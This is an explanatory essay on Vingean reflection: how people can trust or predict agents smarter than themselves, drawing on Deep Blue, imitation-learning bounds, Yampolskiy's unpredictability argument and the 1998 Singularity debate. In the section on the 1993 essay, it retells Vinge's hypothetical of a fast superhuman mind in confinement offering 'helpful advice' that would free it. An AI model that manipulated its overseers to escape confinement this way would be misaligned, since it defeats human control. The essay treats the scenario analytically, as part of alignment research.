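# Vingean reflection: reasoning about agents more capable than oneself

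## The problem of approving decisions one cannot foresee

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent in abstract terms because one cannot predict exactly what it will do. The agent is usually more capable than the reasoner, and often the reasoner is about to build it. The concept is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, who found in his own writing that an author cannot work out what a character much smarter than the author would do. Artificial intelligence makes this a practical problem, because people who build a machine more capable than themselves have to decide whether to run it before they know what it will decide.

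The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (roughly, the problem of building AI systems that are safe to run), describes its programmers' position. They decided to run the program without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they understood how it chose its moves. On each turn, it searched a branching tree of its legal moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of the branches and chose the move that led to the best score against the opponent's best defence.

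Someone who understands that procedure can see that it selects for winning. If a programmer had reversed a sign by mistake, so that the program steered towards its worst-scoring positions, a careful reader of the code would have seen that it selected for losing, without predicting a single move. According to Arbital, the programmers reasoned this way to reach a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was "trying to win" and was reasoning effectively to that end. They needed both parts of the belief, because a program must both aim at winning and search well to beat a world champion.

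An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a program or an organisation. Its *policy* is the complete rule that determines what it does in each situation. For a chess program, that means a move for every position that could come up. Its *design* is whatever produces the policy, which for a chess program is the machinery for searching and scoring positions. Deep Blue's programmers approved its design, which they knew because they had written it, without knowing its policy. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, or the later version of itself that an agent becomes by changing its own code.

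It can seem odd that someone who knows an agent's design cannot foresee its decisions, because the design determines the policy. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could in principle work out Deep Blue's moves by doing all its computations on paper. This is true, but nobody would live long enough to finish. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a programme of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the gap with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, a very complicated mechanism carries a ball from the top to one of the exits. Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which mechanism the box contains, but one who knows the mechanism exactly must also know where the ball will come out. This is because the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, the idealised ability to know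 every consequence of what one believes. Real reasoners lack this ability, so they can know the whole mechanism and still be unsure which exit the ball will take.

The problem is hard even to state in theories of rational choice that assume logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when theory places an agent outside the world it acts on. If a logically omniscient agent knows that its future actions will be rational, it also knows which optimal policy it will follow and can predict each action, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee. Such a theory cannot describe the position of Deep Blue's programmers, who had good reason to expect strong moves but could not say in advance what they would be.

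*Vinge's principle*, which some writers call the Vingean principle, says that in a rich domain a less capable agent cannot predict a more capable one's exact actions, and so has to approve a successor's design without knowing them. A *rich domain* is one too complex for the reasoner to know the best action in every situation, such as chess. The usual argument for the principle is that anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain for most adults. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* points out that most adults who have played a few games know the best play, and that a first player who uses it can always force at least a draw, however capable the opponent.

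Chess is a mild case because its rules are few and every player knows them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that rich domains, including human psychology, are more likely to have rules or properties that people have not discovered. Someone trying to imagine how a very capable agent might persuade a person cannot foresee its strategy, and quite possibly doesn't know some of the facts about psychology that the strategy would rely on.

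As the programmers grew more confident in the program's strength, they could also be more confident that it would win, even though they became less able to predict its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for this combination of uncertainty about a capable agent's next action and confidence in the outcome it will bring about. The entry expressly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds more capable than their own.

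### From a rejected story to a research problem

Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", was about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to increase a mind's powers. It appeared in *Analog* in 1966. Vinge never wrote the sequel he considered the important one, about the first amplified human. He once tried something like it, but John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it. Vinge recalls in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage reprinted in GreaterWrong's *Vinge law*, that Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

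The lesson for writers was to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Vinge adds an option Campbell never mentioned, which is to wait until the superman is senile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later rephrased the lesson as Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Yudkowsky allows that authors can cheat a little. They can plant the means of a solution several chapters before the character has to find it on the spot, set only puzzles the character can solve, and decree that a plan that sounds good will work, though many such plans fail in real life.

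An author has to supply each of a character's decisions, so the character can't make a decision that the author could not have thought of. Deep Blue's programmers did not have to supply its moves. The machine produced them, and they could be better than anything the programmers would have found. The obstacle that stopped Vinge from writing his story therefore did not stop anyone from building the machine. But the programmers needed grounds for running it other than having reviewed its decisions, and unlike an author, they could not decree that its plans would work.

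The name entered technical work through Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who wrote of a "Vingean principle" in 2013, according to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. The agenda connects the name with Vinge's better-known essay on the coming of superhuman intelligence (Vinge 1993, in *Technological Singularity*) and does not mention Campbell's letter. Arbital's entries trace the name to the letter.

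In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made the subject a distinct research problem with their technical report *Vingean Reflection*. Its abstract, quoted in MIRI's announcement *New report*, describes an AI system that becomes able to improve itself and may come to far surpass human intelligence. The people who built the first version will not design the later ones, so whether the result serves human interests depends on how reliably the first version reasons about much more intelligent versions of itself. Fallenstein and Soares argue that theorists should study formal models in which the reasoner cannot work out what its successor will do. They argue that expected utility maximisation does not meet this requirement, though it is the usual model of a rational agent, in which the agent picks the action with the best average result. In the formal models they review, agents instead prove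 things about their successors.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives a reason to doubt that this is ordinary software checking on a larger scale. Existing methods of program verification could perhaps ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would pose a different problem, because it would have far more autonomy and its value would lie partly in strategies that nobody else has thought of. A parent agent cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every scenario. If it could, it would already know all of the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

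### Successors, strangers and oneself

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving agent must reason abstractly about its smarter successors, because an agent that could foresee their every action would already be as intelligent as they are. Arbital applies the principle to any more intelligent agent, whoever built it, and derives the point about successors as a consequence. Most writers conflate the two versions, but they apply to different people. Only the general version applied to Kasparov when he played Deep Blue, since he could not foresee its moves but was not asked to approve its design. Both versions applied to the programmers, who, unlike Kasparov, could inspect the program and change it before the match.

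An agent that builds its successor has a real advantage, but it can overestimate that advantage. Demski and Garrabrant write that each side, in a sense, has all the power. The initial agent decides exactly what to build, but the successor is much more intelligent, so the initial agent is a poor supervisor of it. They do not think this problem is unique to machines. A royal house has to arrange its own succession, and the founders of an organisation want it to keep to its purpose after they have stopped watching it.

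The same problem arises within a single mind. Arbital gives the example of a chess player that can reason about its own thinking and is deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player would not spend the minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. To keep thinking, it must believe that those thoughts will aim at winning and will help. It has to form this belief without knowing what the thoughts will be, because if it already knew them, it would not need the extra minute.

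The player who decides a minute from now is an example with the same structure as that of a person and Deep Blue, although the gap in ability is tiny by comparison. The later player will have seen something that the earlier one has not, and the earlier one hands over the decision before learning what it is. Demski and Garrabrant go further and hold that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Their everyday example is a driver who plans the route to an unfamiliar city but not each step, trusting a later self to deal with the details. They think the term Vingean reflection ought to capture this ability to trust that one's future self will apply its intelligence to one's present goals, without being able to predict precisely what it will do. Demski was still working on when such trust is warranted six years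 later, in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which examines the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

The chess player also shows that an agent may not endorse the way it thinks. Suppose the player has noticed that it tends to talk itself out of good ideas in its third minute on a move. It would do better to stop after two minutes and, if it could rewrite itself, to remove the habit. Arbital calls an agent reflectively stable when it thinks the way it wants thinking to be done. An agent that isn't reflectively stable has a reason to build successors that think differently. If it does, it can no longer trust them on the grounds that they will think as it does.

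People who have to decide about a more capable agent face two separate questions, which are easy to confuse in the story of Deep Blue. One is what they can know about the agent, including its moves, the results it will get and the means it is likely to use. The other is what would justify approving its decisions. Kasparov could believe as firmly as any programmer at IBM that Deep Blue was playing to win and was good at it, but that belief gave him no reason to welcome its moves. Approval can also be justified with little understanding of how the agent decides. A patient may sensibly follow a doctor whose advice has turned out well for twenty years while understanding almost nothing about how the doctor arrives at it.

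The programmers' justification came from the design, and the patient's comes from a track record. In some cases, one can instead check the more capable agent's answer once the agent has produced it, as a person can check that a key fits a lock without knowing how to cut one. In chess, the rules define a win, so it is clear what a good result would be whichever method one uses. Elsewhere, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, an agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down, and it can then be quite certain that its successor will succeed without knowing whether it should want that success.

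## Whether a smarter agent's moves can be predicted

The argument that people cannot know a more capable agent's exact moves is a proof by contradiction. If a weaker player, with a fixed amount of time per move and fixed tools such as a board and a pencil, could name a stronger player's move in every position, it could play those moves itself and get the same results. It would then be just as strong as the other player, which contradicts the assumption that it is weaker with that time and those tools. The weaker player therefore cannot name every move.

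The copying argument shows only that the weaker player, within those limits, must fail to predict at least one of the stronger player's moves. It need not miss any particular move, or most moves, and someone with more time or a better computer might miss none. The argument also assumes that anyone who can name a move can make it. This is true in chess but not in tennis, where a spectator may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the ball there. If the stronger player picks at random among several good moves, nobody can name its choice in advance, but the argument still applies to the probabilities, because a weaker player who knew them could pick at random in the same proportions.

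### Extra time, copies and simple games

The limits on time and tools also exclude the case of a person who works out Deep Blue's moves on paper. Anyone who lived long enough to finish could play as well as the program, though very slowly, and so would no longer be the weaker player. Arbital claims only that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

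A quicker way to predict a program's moves is to run a second copy of it. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can find out its move in any position, and can also use it to beat Kasparov. A developer can try a program on thousands of test positions before a match, but learns its moves only in those positions. Chess positions are easy to reproduce exactly, but an agent that deals with people and markets will meet situations that nobody can set up for the copy in advance.

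The argument doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because no one can play better than an adult who knows the best play. Arbital accepts this exception for domains that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed, but few real situations are closed. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player could do in an actual game of chess, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or switching pieces while the opponent looks away, and most of these would also work in noughts and crosses.

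For this reason, the entry *rich domain* ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than chess or Go played strictly by the rules. According to the entry, a rich domain must be complex, and it must also be hard to prove that some goal is out of reach. The copying argument requires only complexity, which chess has even without bribery.

### How much a weaker player can still predict

Even in chess, a beginner can predict a champion's move with certainty when only one move is legal. Many recaptures are almost as obvious. Strong play can also be familiar for long stretches. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the chess program AlphaZero mostly played in line with human theory, though it could easily beat any human.

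A predictor that is good at single moves may still predict few whole games. Suppose it is right about 95% of a stronger player's moves, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability that the first mistake comes at step t as ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the first mistake comes at step 20 on average, and more often than not by step 14.

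The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that prediction errors are independent. A predictor could reach the same average accuracy by correctly predicting every move in the quiet half of the games and 90% of the moves in the other half. It would predict about 51% of games perfectly. Prediction errors in chess probably cluster like this, because a complicated position tends to stay complicated for several moves.

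Engineers who run large language models measure something similar. To save time, they have a small model guess the next few words or parts of words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, tried this with two small, older models, one about six times the size of the other. The larger model accepted about 54% of the guesses. If guesses are again assumed to be independent, the chance that it accepts three in a row is 14% for mathematics and 18% for chat. In every kind of task, the third guess was accepted slightly more often than the first. Abdellatif attributes this to the first word committing the sentence to a direction, which leaves fewer ways to continue.

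Even a small error rate can leave a weaker player far behind a stronger one, and the gap can be bounded. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a theorem about a learner that imitates an expert over T steps and can lose up to one point on each. If the learner acts differently from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, it loses at most T²ε more points in total than the expert does. The chance that it slips at least once is at most Tε, and after a slip it may find itself in unfamiliar situations and lose a point on every remaining step.

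A chess game has only one result, so in chess the gap is at most Tε. Suppose that, against the same opponents and in games of 40 moves, the stronger player scores 90% and the weaker one 40%. The weaker player must then mispredict at least 0.5/40 of the stronger player's moves, or one in 80. This bound therefore doesn't rule out a much weaker player predicting almost 99% of the moves correctly.

Real imitators miss far more than that. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16 without searching ahead. Small test networks picked Stockfish's preferred move in 57% to 63% of positions, depending on what they had learned to predict. Many of the misses probably did little harm, because a position often has several moves of nearly equal value. The largest network reached a rating of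 2895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament between engines, however, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2711. Under the usual rating formula, Stockfish would be expected to score about nine points in ten games against it.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, warn against calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. They also argue that imitating a stronger player falls short because the moves a searching engine prefers are not always the ones most likely to win for a player that cannot search, and such a player soon reaches positions unlike those in the engine's games. When they let an imitating network learn from games against itself, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing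 strength held steady or rose slightly. A weaker player can therefore do better by departing from some of the stronger player's choices.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) generalized the copying argument to superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He argued that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

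This version fails because it sets no limit on time or tools. With unlimited time and paper, a person could execute the superintelligence's program by hand and so predict its decisions. If that makes the person as smart as the system, then no program is smarter than a person with enough time and paper, and there are no superintelligences. If it doesn't, then making the same decisions as a system is not enough to make someone as smart as it is. The proof needs limits on time and tools, and with them it establishes only what the chess version does.

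The proof also doesn't rule out predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* limits the claim to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this does not follow. If a chess program's code generates only legal moves, someone who cannot predict its next move can still be sure it will be legal. A safety guarantee could likewise rule out harmful actions without identifying the action the system will take. The proof also does not support Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, since the copying argument does not involve proportions.

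### Limits that apply to every program

Yampolskiy cites two older results in support of unpredictability, Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility. Both concern programs in general, and neither depends on one agent being smarter than another.

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way, such as producing a certain output. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applies this reasoning to safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. Given a program with no unsafe step of its own, we could write a new program that runs it and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if the original finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any such program finishes. Mathematicians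 have proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, a problem known as the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can ensure that a superintelligence is safe. CSER replied that the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, whereas developers need to judge only the program they have written. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, add that the same reasoning would count against reliable calculators, since no general method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like one. They still see a difficulty for systems that can run any program, which they think include language models. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build a system that does not run arbitrary programs.

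Rice's theorem limits all agents equally, however intelligent they are. A superintelligence could not solve the halting problem for every program any more than a person can, and the programs it fails on need not be intelligent. The copying argument, by contrast, compares two particular players, and it applies even to a chess engine that always stops and makes a move when its time runs out.

Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. There may be no shortcut, which helps explain why working through a program by hand can take so long. Even simple rules can produce irreducible behaviour, so intelligence is not the obstacle. Rougher predictions may still be possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable when one describes only their large-scale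 behaviour.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think intelligence is itself an obstacle to prediction. They argue that no intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before it deliberates. A usable safety test would have to be simpler than the system it tests, so a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the test to itself and learn its decision in advance. Because this contradicts their first claim, they conclude that no such test can exist.

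The claim that people cannot know what they will decide before deliberating rests on intuition, not a proof from first principles, and it seems too strong for the argument it supports. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will serve until they think it over, but they can be confident beforehand that they won't decide to poison the guests. A safety test would only have to rule out harmful decisions like poisoning.

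An agent of any intelligence can also be unpredictable because its surroundings have changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an agent is unpredictable when it learns that some features of its environment have changed, but not exactly how, because in the worst case it might interpret the change in any way.

### Options that nobody imagined

Someone who fails to predict a chess move could still have listed it, since a typical position has only about 30 legal moves. Outside games, there is usually no such list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* is about agents that can do things nobody thought of, because people cannot hold all of the agents' options in mind.

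According to Arbital, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's principle. This is a reasonable expectation, but the copying argument does not prove it. An agent is uncontainable if it has options that people did not think of, but a stronger agent can also win with options that people considered and misjudged. For example, a chess player can reject a move as bad and then watch a stronger player win with it.

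In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a solution even if someone showed it to them. The entry *strong uncontainability* describes a person from the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth cool their houses. The person might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they saw its exact blueprint, they would not expect it to work unless they knew how pressure relates to temperature and that electricity can drive a compressor. An explanation could supply that knowledge. The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence might have solutions that nobody could explain to people even afterwards.

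One reason to expect strong uncontainability is historical. People in the tenth century could not have set limits on the technology of the twentieth, and people today may be no better placed to say what is possible. But some domains seem well understood. Chemists have good reason to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence that any agent's abilities are limited, since faster-than-light travel, for instance, would make that absence harder to explain. An agent may be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. Strong uncontainability is more plausible in human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising weaknesses, than in chemistry.

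### Unpredictable without being better

A stronger agent must be unpredictable in some positions, but unpredictability does not prove that an agent is stronger. Arbital gives the example of a program that searches among options people handle badly. The program may keep surprising people even though it is less competent than they are overall.

Chess engines have the same trouble with weaker players. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, compared several programs' choices with the moves people made in online games. At its deepest setting in the comparison, Stockfish matched the moves of master players 44.6% of the time, advanced players 39.8%, and the least accomplished group, called skilled, 36.9%. Stockfish chose the move it rated best, not the one a person was most likely to play, so it matched the weakest players least often. Maia-2, a program that Tang and colleagues trained on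 human games, predicted between 52% and 54% of the moves in each group. Training on weaker players' games can thus overcome part of the difficulty, though Maia-2 still missed almost half of their moves.

A stronger player can even lose because it fails to predict what a weaker one is doing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, not by playing Go well but by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the same method without a computer. The programs were better than KataGo at beating KataGo, so they count as weaker only when judged by their play against other opponents. KataGo was far superior by that measure, but it still failed to predict where their moves were leading.

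## Vinge's view that superhuman minds are unknowable, and its critics

The copying argument shows that a weaker agent cannot foresee all of a stronger one's decisions. Vinge made a much broader claim, that once there are minds greater than human, people cannot know what the world will be like. He first published it in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that he describes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the main passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge expected people to create intelligences greater than their own soon. He thought history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding".

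Mathematicians and physicists use the word *singularity* for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Vinge explained in 1998 that he intended this sense of the word and never meant that anything would become infinite. Others call the same idea a *prediction horizon*. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a dialogue between two writers on future technology, defines this horizon as a time beyond which people can no longer say anything useful about the future.

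Such a horizon requires more than ordinary ignorance of the future. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post from the late 1990s, points out that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898 either. The post takes Vinge to be worried about something worse, an inability to imagine the possibilities at all. This is close to what Arbital calls uncontainability, but applied to a whole civilisation.

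### The 1993 essay

Vinge (1993) made the fullest case for this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Part of his evidence came from his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology might do. According to Vinge, they could once place whatever they couldn't imagine millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a post-human age, but now even interplanetary ones did.

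This is good evidence about novelists, who have to supply every decision their characters make. Someone deciding whether to run a machine needs much less, such as a good reason to believe it won't poison the water supply.

Vinge's more general argument starts from two ways a mind could surpass a human one. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind of human quality that runs faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better mind, not just a faster one. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but thought the difference was profound.

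Even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to confine. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. In the time the prisoner does a year of thinking, the masters do about 32 seconds' worth. Vinge had little doubt that within some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

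The masters could not foresee this advice, but they could still understand it, because speed makes a mind unpredictable in practice without making it incomprehensible. If they had a full record of the prisoner's reasoning, they could follow every step, like the person who works through Deep Blue's computations on paper. But by the time they had followed one year of that reasoning, the prisoner would be a million years further on.

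To illustrate why superhuman minds might be incomprehensible, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living." He clearly expected that it would not, unless someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Speed cannot make up for every difference in quality, so people might never understand a mind as far above theirs as theirs are above a dog's, however long they thought about it.

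The dog example makes it plausible that some minds can never reach certain thoughts, but it doesn't show that human minds are limited in the same way, or that superhuman minds would think thoughts beyond that limit. To support these further claims, Vinge compared people with animals more generally. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would take the world as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. But this comparison is mostly about speed, which characterizes weak superhumanity. Vinge acknowledged its limits, writing that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

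Vinge did nevertheless speculate about strongly superhuman minds. They would probably exchange information at many rates, some far higher than speech allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He thought some notions of ethics would still apply, perhaps including a rule he attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Yet two years later he told *Wired*, in an interview archived by Elon University, that things were "completely unknowable" beyond that point. His critics objected to this phrase.

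### The exchange of 1998

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records comments from thirteen of them, a reply from Vinge, and an open discussion on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge noticed that the commentators objected most often to his claim of unknowability, whereas most people he had talked to earlier doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

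The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He doubted that the third would follow even if the first two were true. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so tended to create a mental block.

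Bostrom stressed how strong the claim is. It means that people know little about the world after superintelligence and have no way to find out. If this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could tell where any present action would lead. The claim could still be true, but anyone who prepares for superintelligence has already rejected it, at least in part. Vinge had seen the same difficulty in 1993, when he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions but, as with starting an avalanche, might not know which push was right.

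Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that if several independent agents competed, which he suspected might not happen, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. The prediction about space relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. It also conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations seem to be missing because they are too strange for anyone to interact with. Vinge partly conceded this point, telling another commentator, the novelist David Brin, that if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, that would explain the apparent absence of aliens better than the singularity does.

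Bostrom's boldest proposal was the *track hypothesis*. He argued that people will build or become the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence what these minds value. He thought the most influential people of the time would plausibly hold only a fairly small number of values. Each value defines an *attractor*, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and a superintelligence would have the technology to reach it. The future therefore has several possible tracks, and once events are on one of them, they follow it to its end. Someone who knew which value would win could predict the final state without knowing the steps that lead to it.

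Bostrom recognized that this knowledge might be rather limited. It could be hard to compute what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and people might have no idea what living in it would feel like. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the makers' values will be transferred to the machine intact. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values nobody intended. He also thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If such mistakes are likely, the makers' values are a poor guide to the track, and the list of possible tracks becomes very long. The hypothesis then supports only a conditional prediction, that a superintelligence with a given goal will move the world towards it.

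### Goldfish and general minds

Hanson criticized Vinge's claim that people would understand post-humans as little as goldfish understand people. Vinge seemed to him to be ranking all minds on a single scale and assuming that none can understand another much higher up. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, and that the size of the gap has little to do with their failure.

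People, however, have general language. Hanson pointed out that the best theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. A general system need not be clever. According to Hanson, even some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything people cared to explain in enough detail. On this view, the important factors are whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds.

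Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point by comparing minds to computers. Many people can act as universal computers, able to carry out any program given enough time and memory. Other minds might be faster or hold more, but they would differ from ours as a new computer differs from an old one. Sullivan saw no reason to think that anything surpasses people in the way a computer surpasses a wristwatch.

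He did concede that some ideas might have too many parts for a person to hold in mind, which weakens the argument considerably. A clerk can add up columns of figures without knowing what the company sells. Similarly, someone could carry out each step of a superhuman mind's reasoning without seeing the point of it, because being a universal computer guarantees only that one can execute the steps, not that one can understand them.

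Hanson answered that only individuals have limits on complexity. Groups already understand things that no one person does, and they manage systems too complex for any one person. In the open discussion, Sullivan mentioned hearing that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. People can still build and fly it safely, but they designed it in parts that separate teams could work on, and a superhuman mind's thoughts might not divide up that way.

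People may also lack the concepts they would need to understand a superhuman mind. Hanson accepted this, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain such concepts to people or that people could not develop them. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing-list post from July 1998, cites older researchers' complaint that each generation reinvents the same concepts of mind under new names. One could conclude that the field has already found most of the important concepts. The post argues that a believer in incomprehensible minds must instead conclude that researchers keep reinventing these concepts because people cannot think of the others.

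Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open discussion, pointed out that even insects predict people in some ways. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and this often saves it from capture. Fleas and cockroaches have done very well by living close to people. These insects' instincts cover very little of human behaviour, but that little includes much of what matters to them. Finney thought people might likewise be right about some simple features of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

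This is a good reply because it accepts Vinge's goldfish comparison and still finds some predictability. But its examples are all species that survived. The dodo had no instinct to avoid people and was extinct within a century of meeting them. Butterflies also owe their caution to natural selection over a vast number of generations, and people would have to predict superhuman minds correctly much sooner than that.

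### Physical limits and the end of inquiry

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. But people can predict an event without being certain of it. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made his victory very likely. Nielsen concluded that people can predict something about a future whenever they have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. At the very least, they can rule out some outcomes.

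He thought physics and computer science already did so. Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and there are good reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer, so solving modestly sized cases would take an impractical amount of time and space. If these theories are right, their limits also apply to a superintelligence.

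Vinge conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. He recalled having suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success.

Such limits rule out some outcomes, but we can't use them to predict which of the rest will happen. A superintelligence that cannot signal faster than light can still do almost everything that people would worry about. Nielsen admitted that these constraints were arguably not very interesting, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would change.

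Anders Sandberg, who wrote about future technologies, was more worried about how the idea affected discussion. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, quoted Sandberg's complaint that many conversations stop when somebody declares the world after the singularity unpredictable, just as some religious believers stop discussing a question once they invoke the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint, saying that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

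Sandberg objects that calling superhuman minds unknowable ends inquiry, but the claim could still be true. His objection is a reason to require stronger evidence than an analogy with goldfish before telling others to stop looking.

### How much Vinge gave up

Vinge opened his reply by reducing his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The second claim is much weaker than "completely unknowable", because such progress may still be partly understandable. Vinge could therefore hold this view and accept every prediction that Bostrom and Nielsen made.

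Vinge also admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. His intuition was against it, and he said that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble distributed computer systems. He thought that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from human ones. Hanson (1998) granted that possibility in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list.

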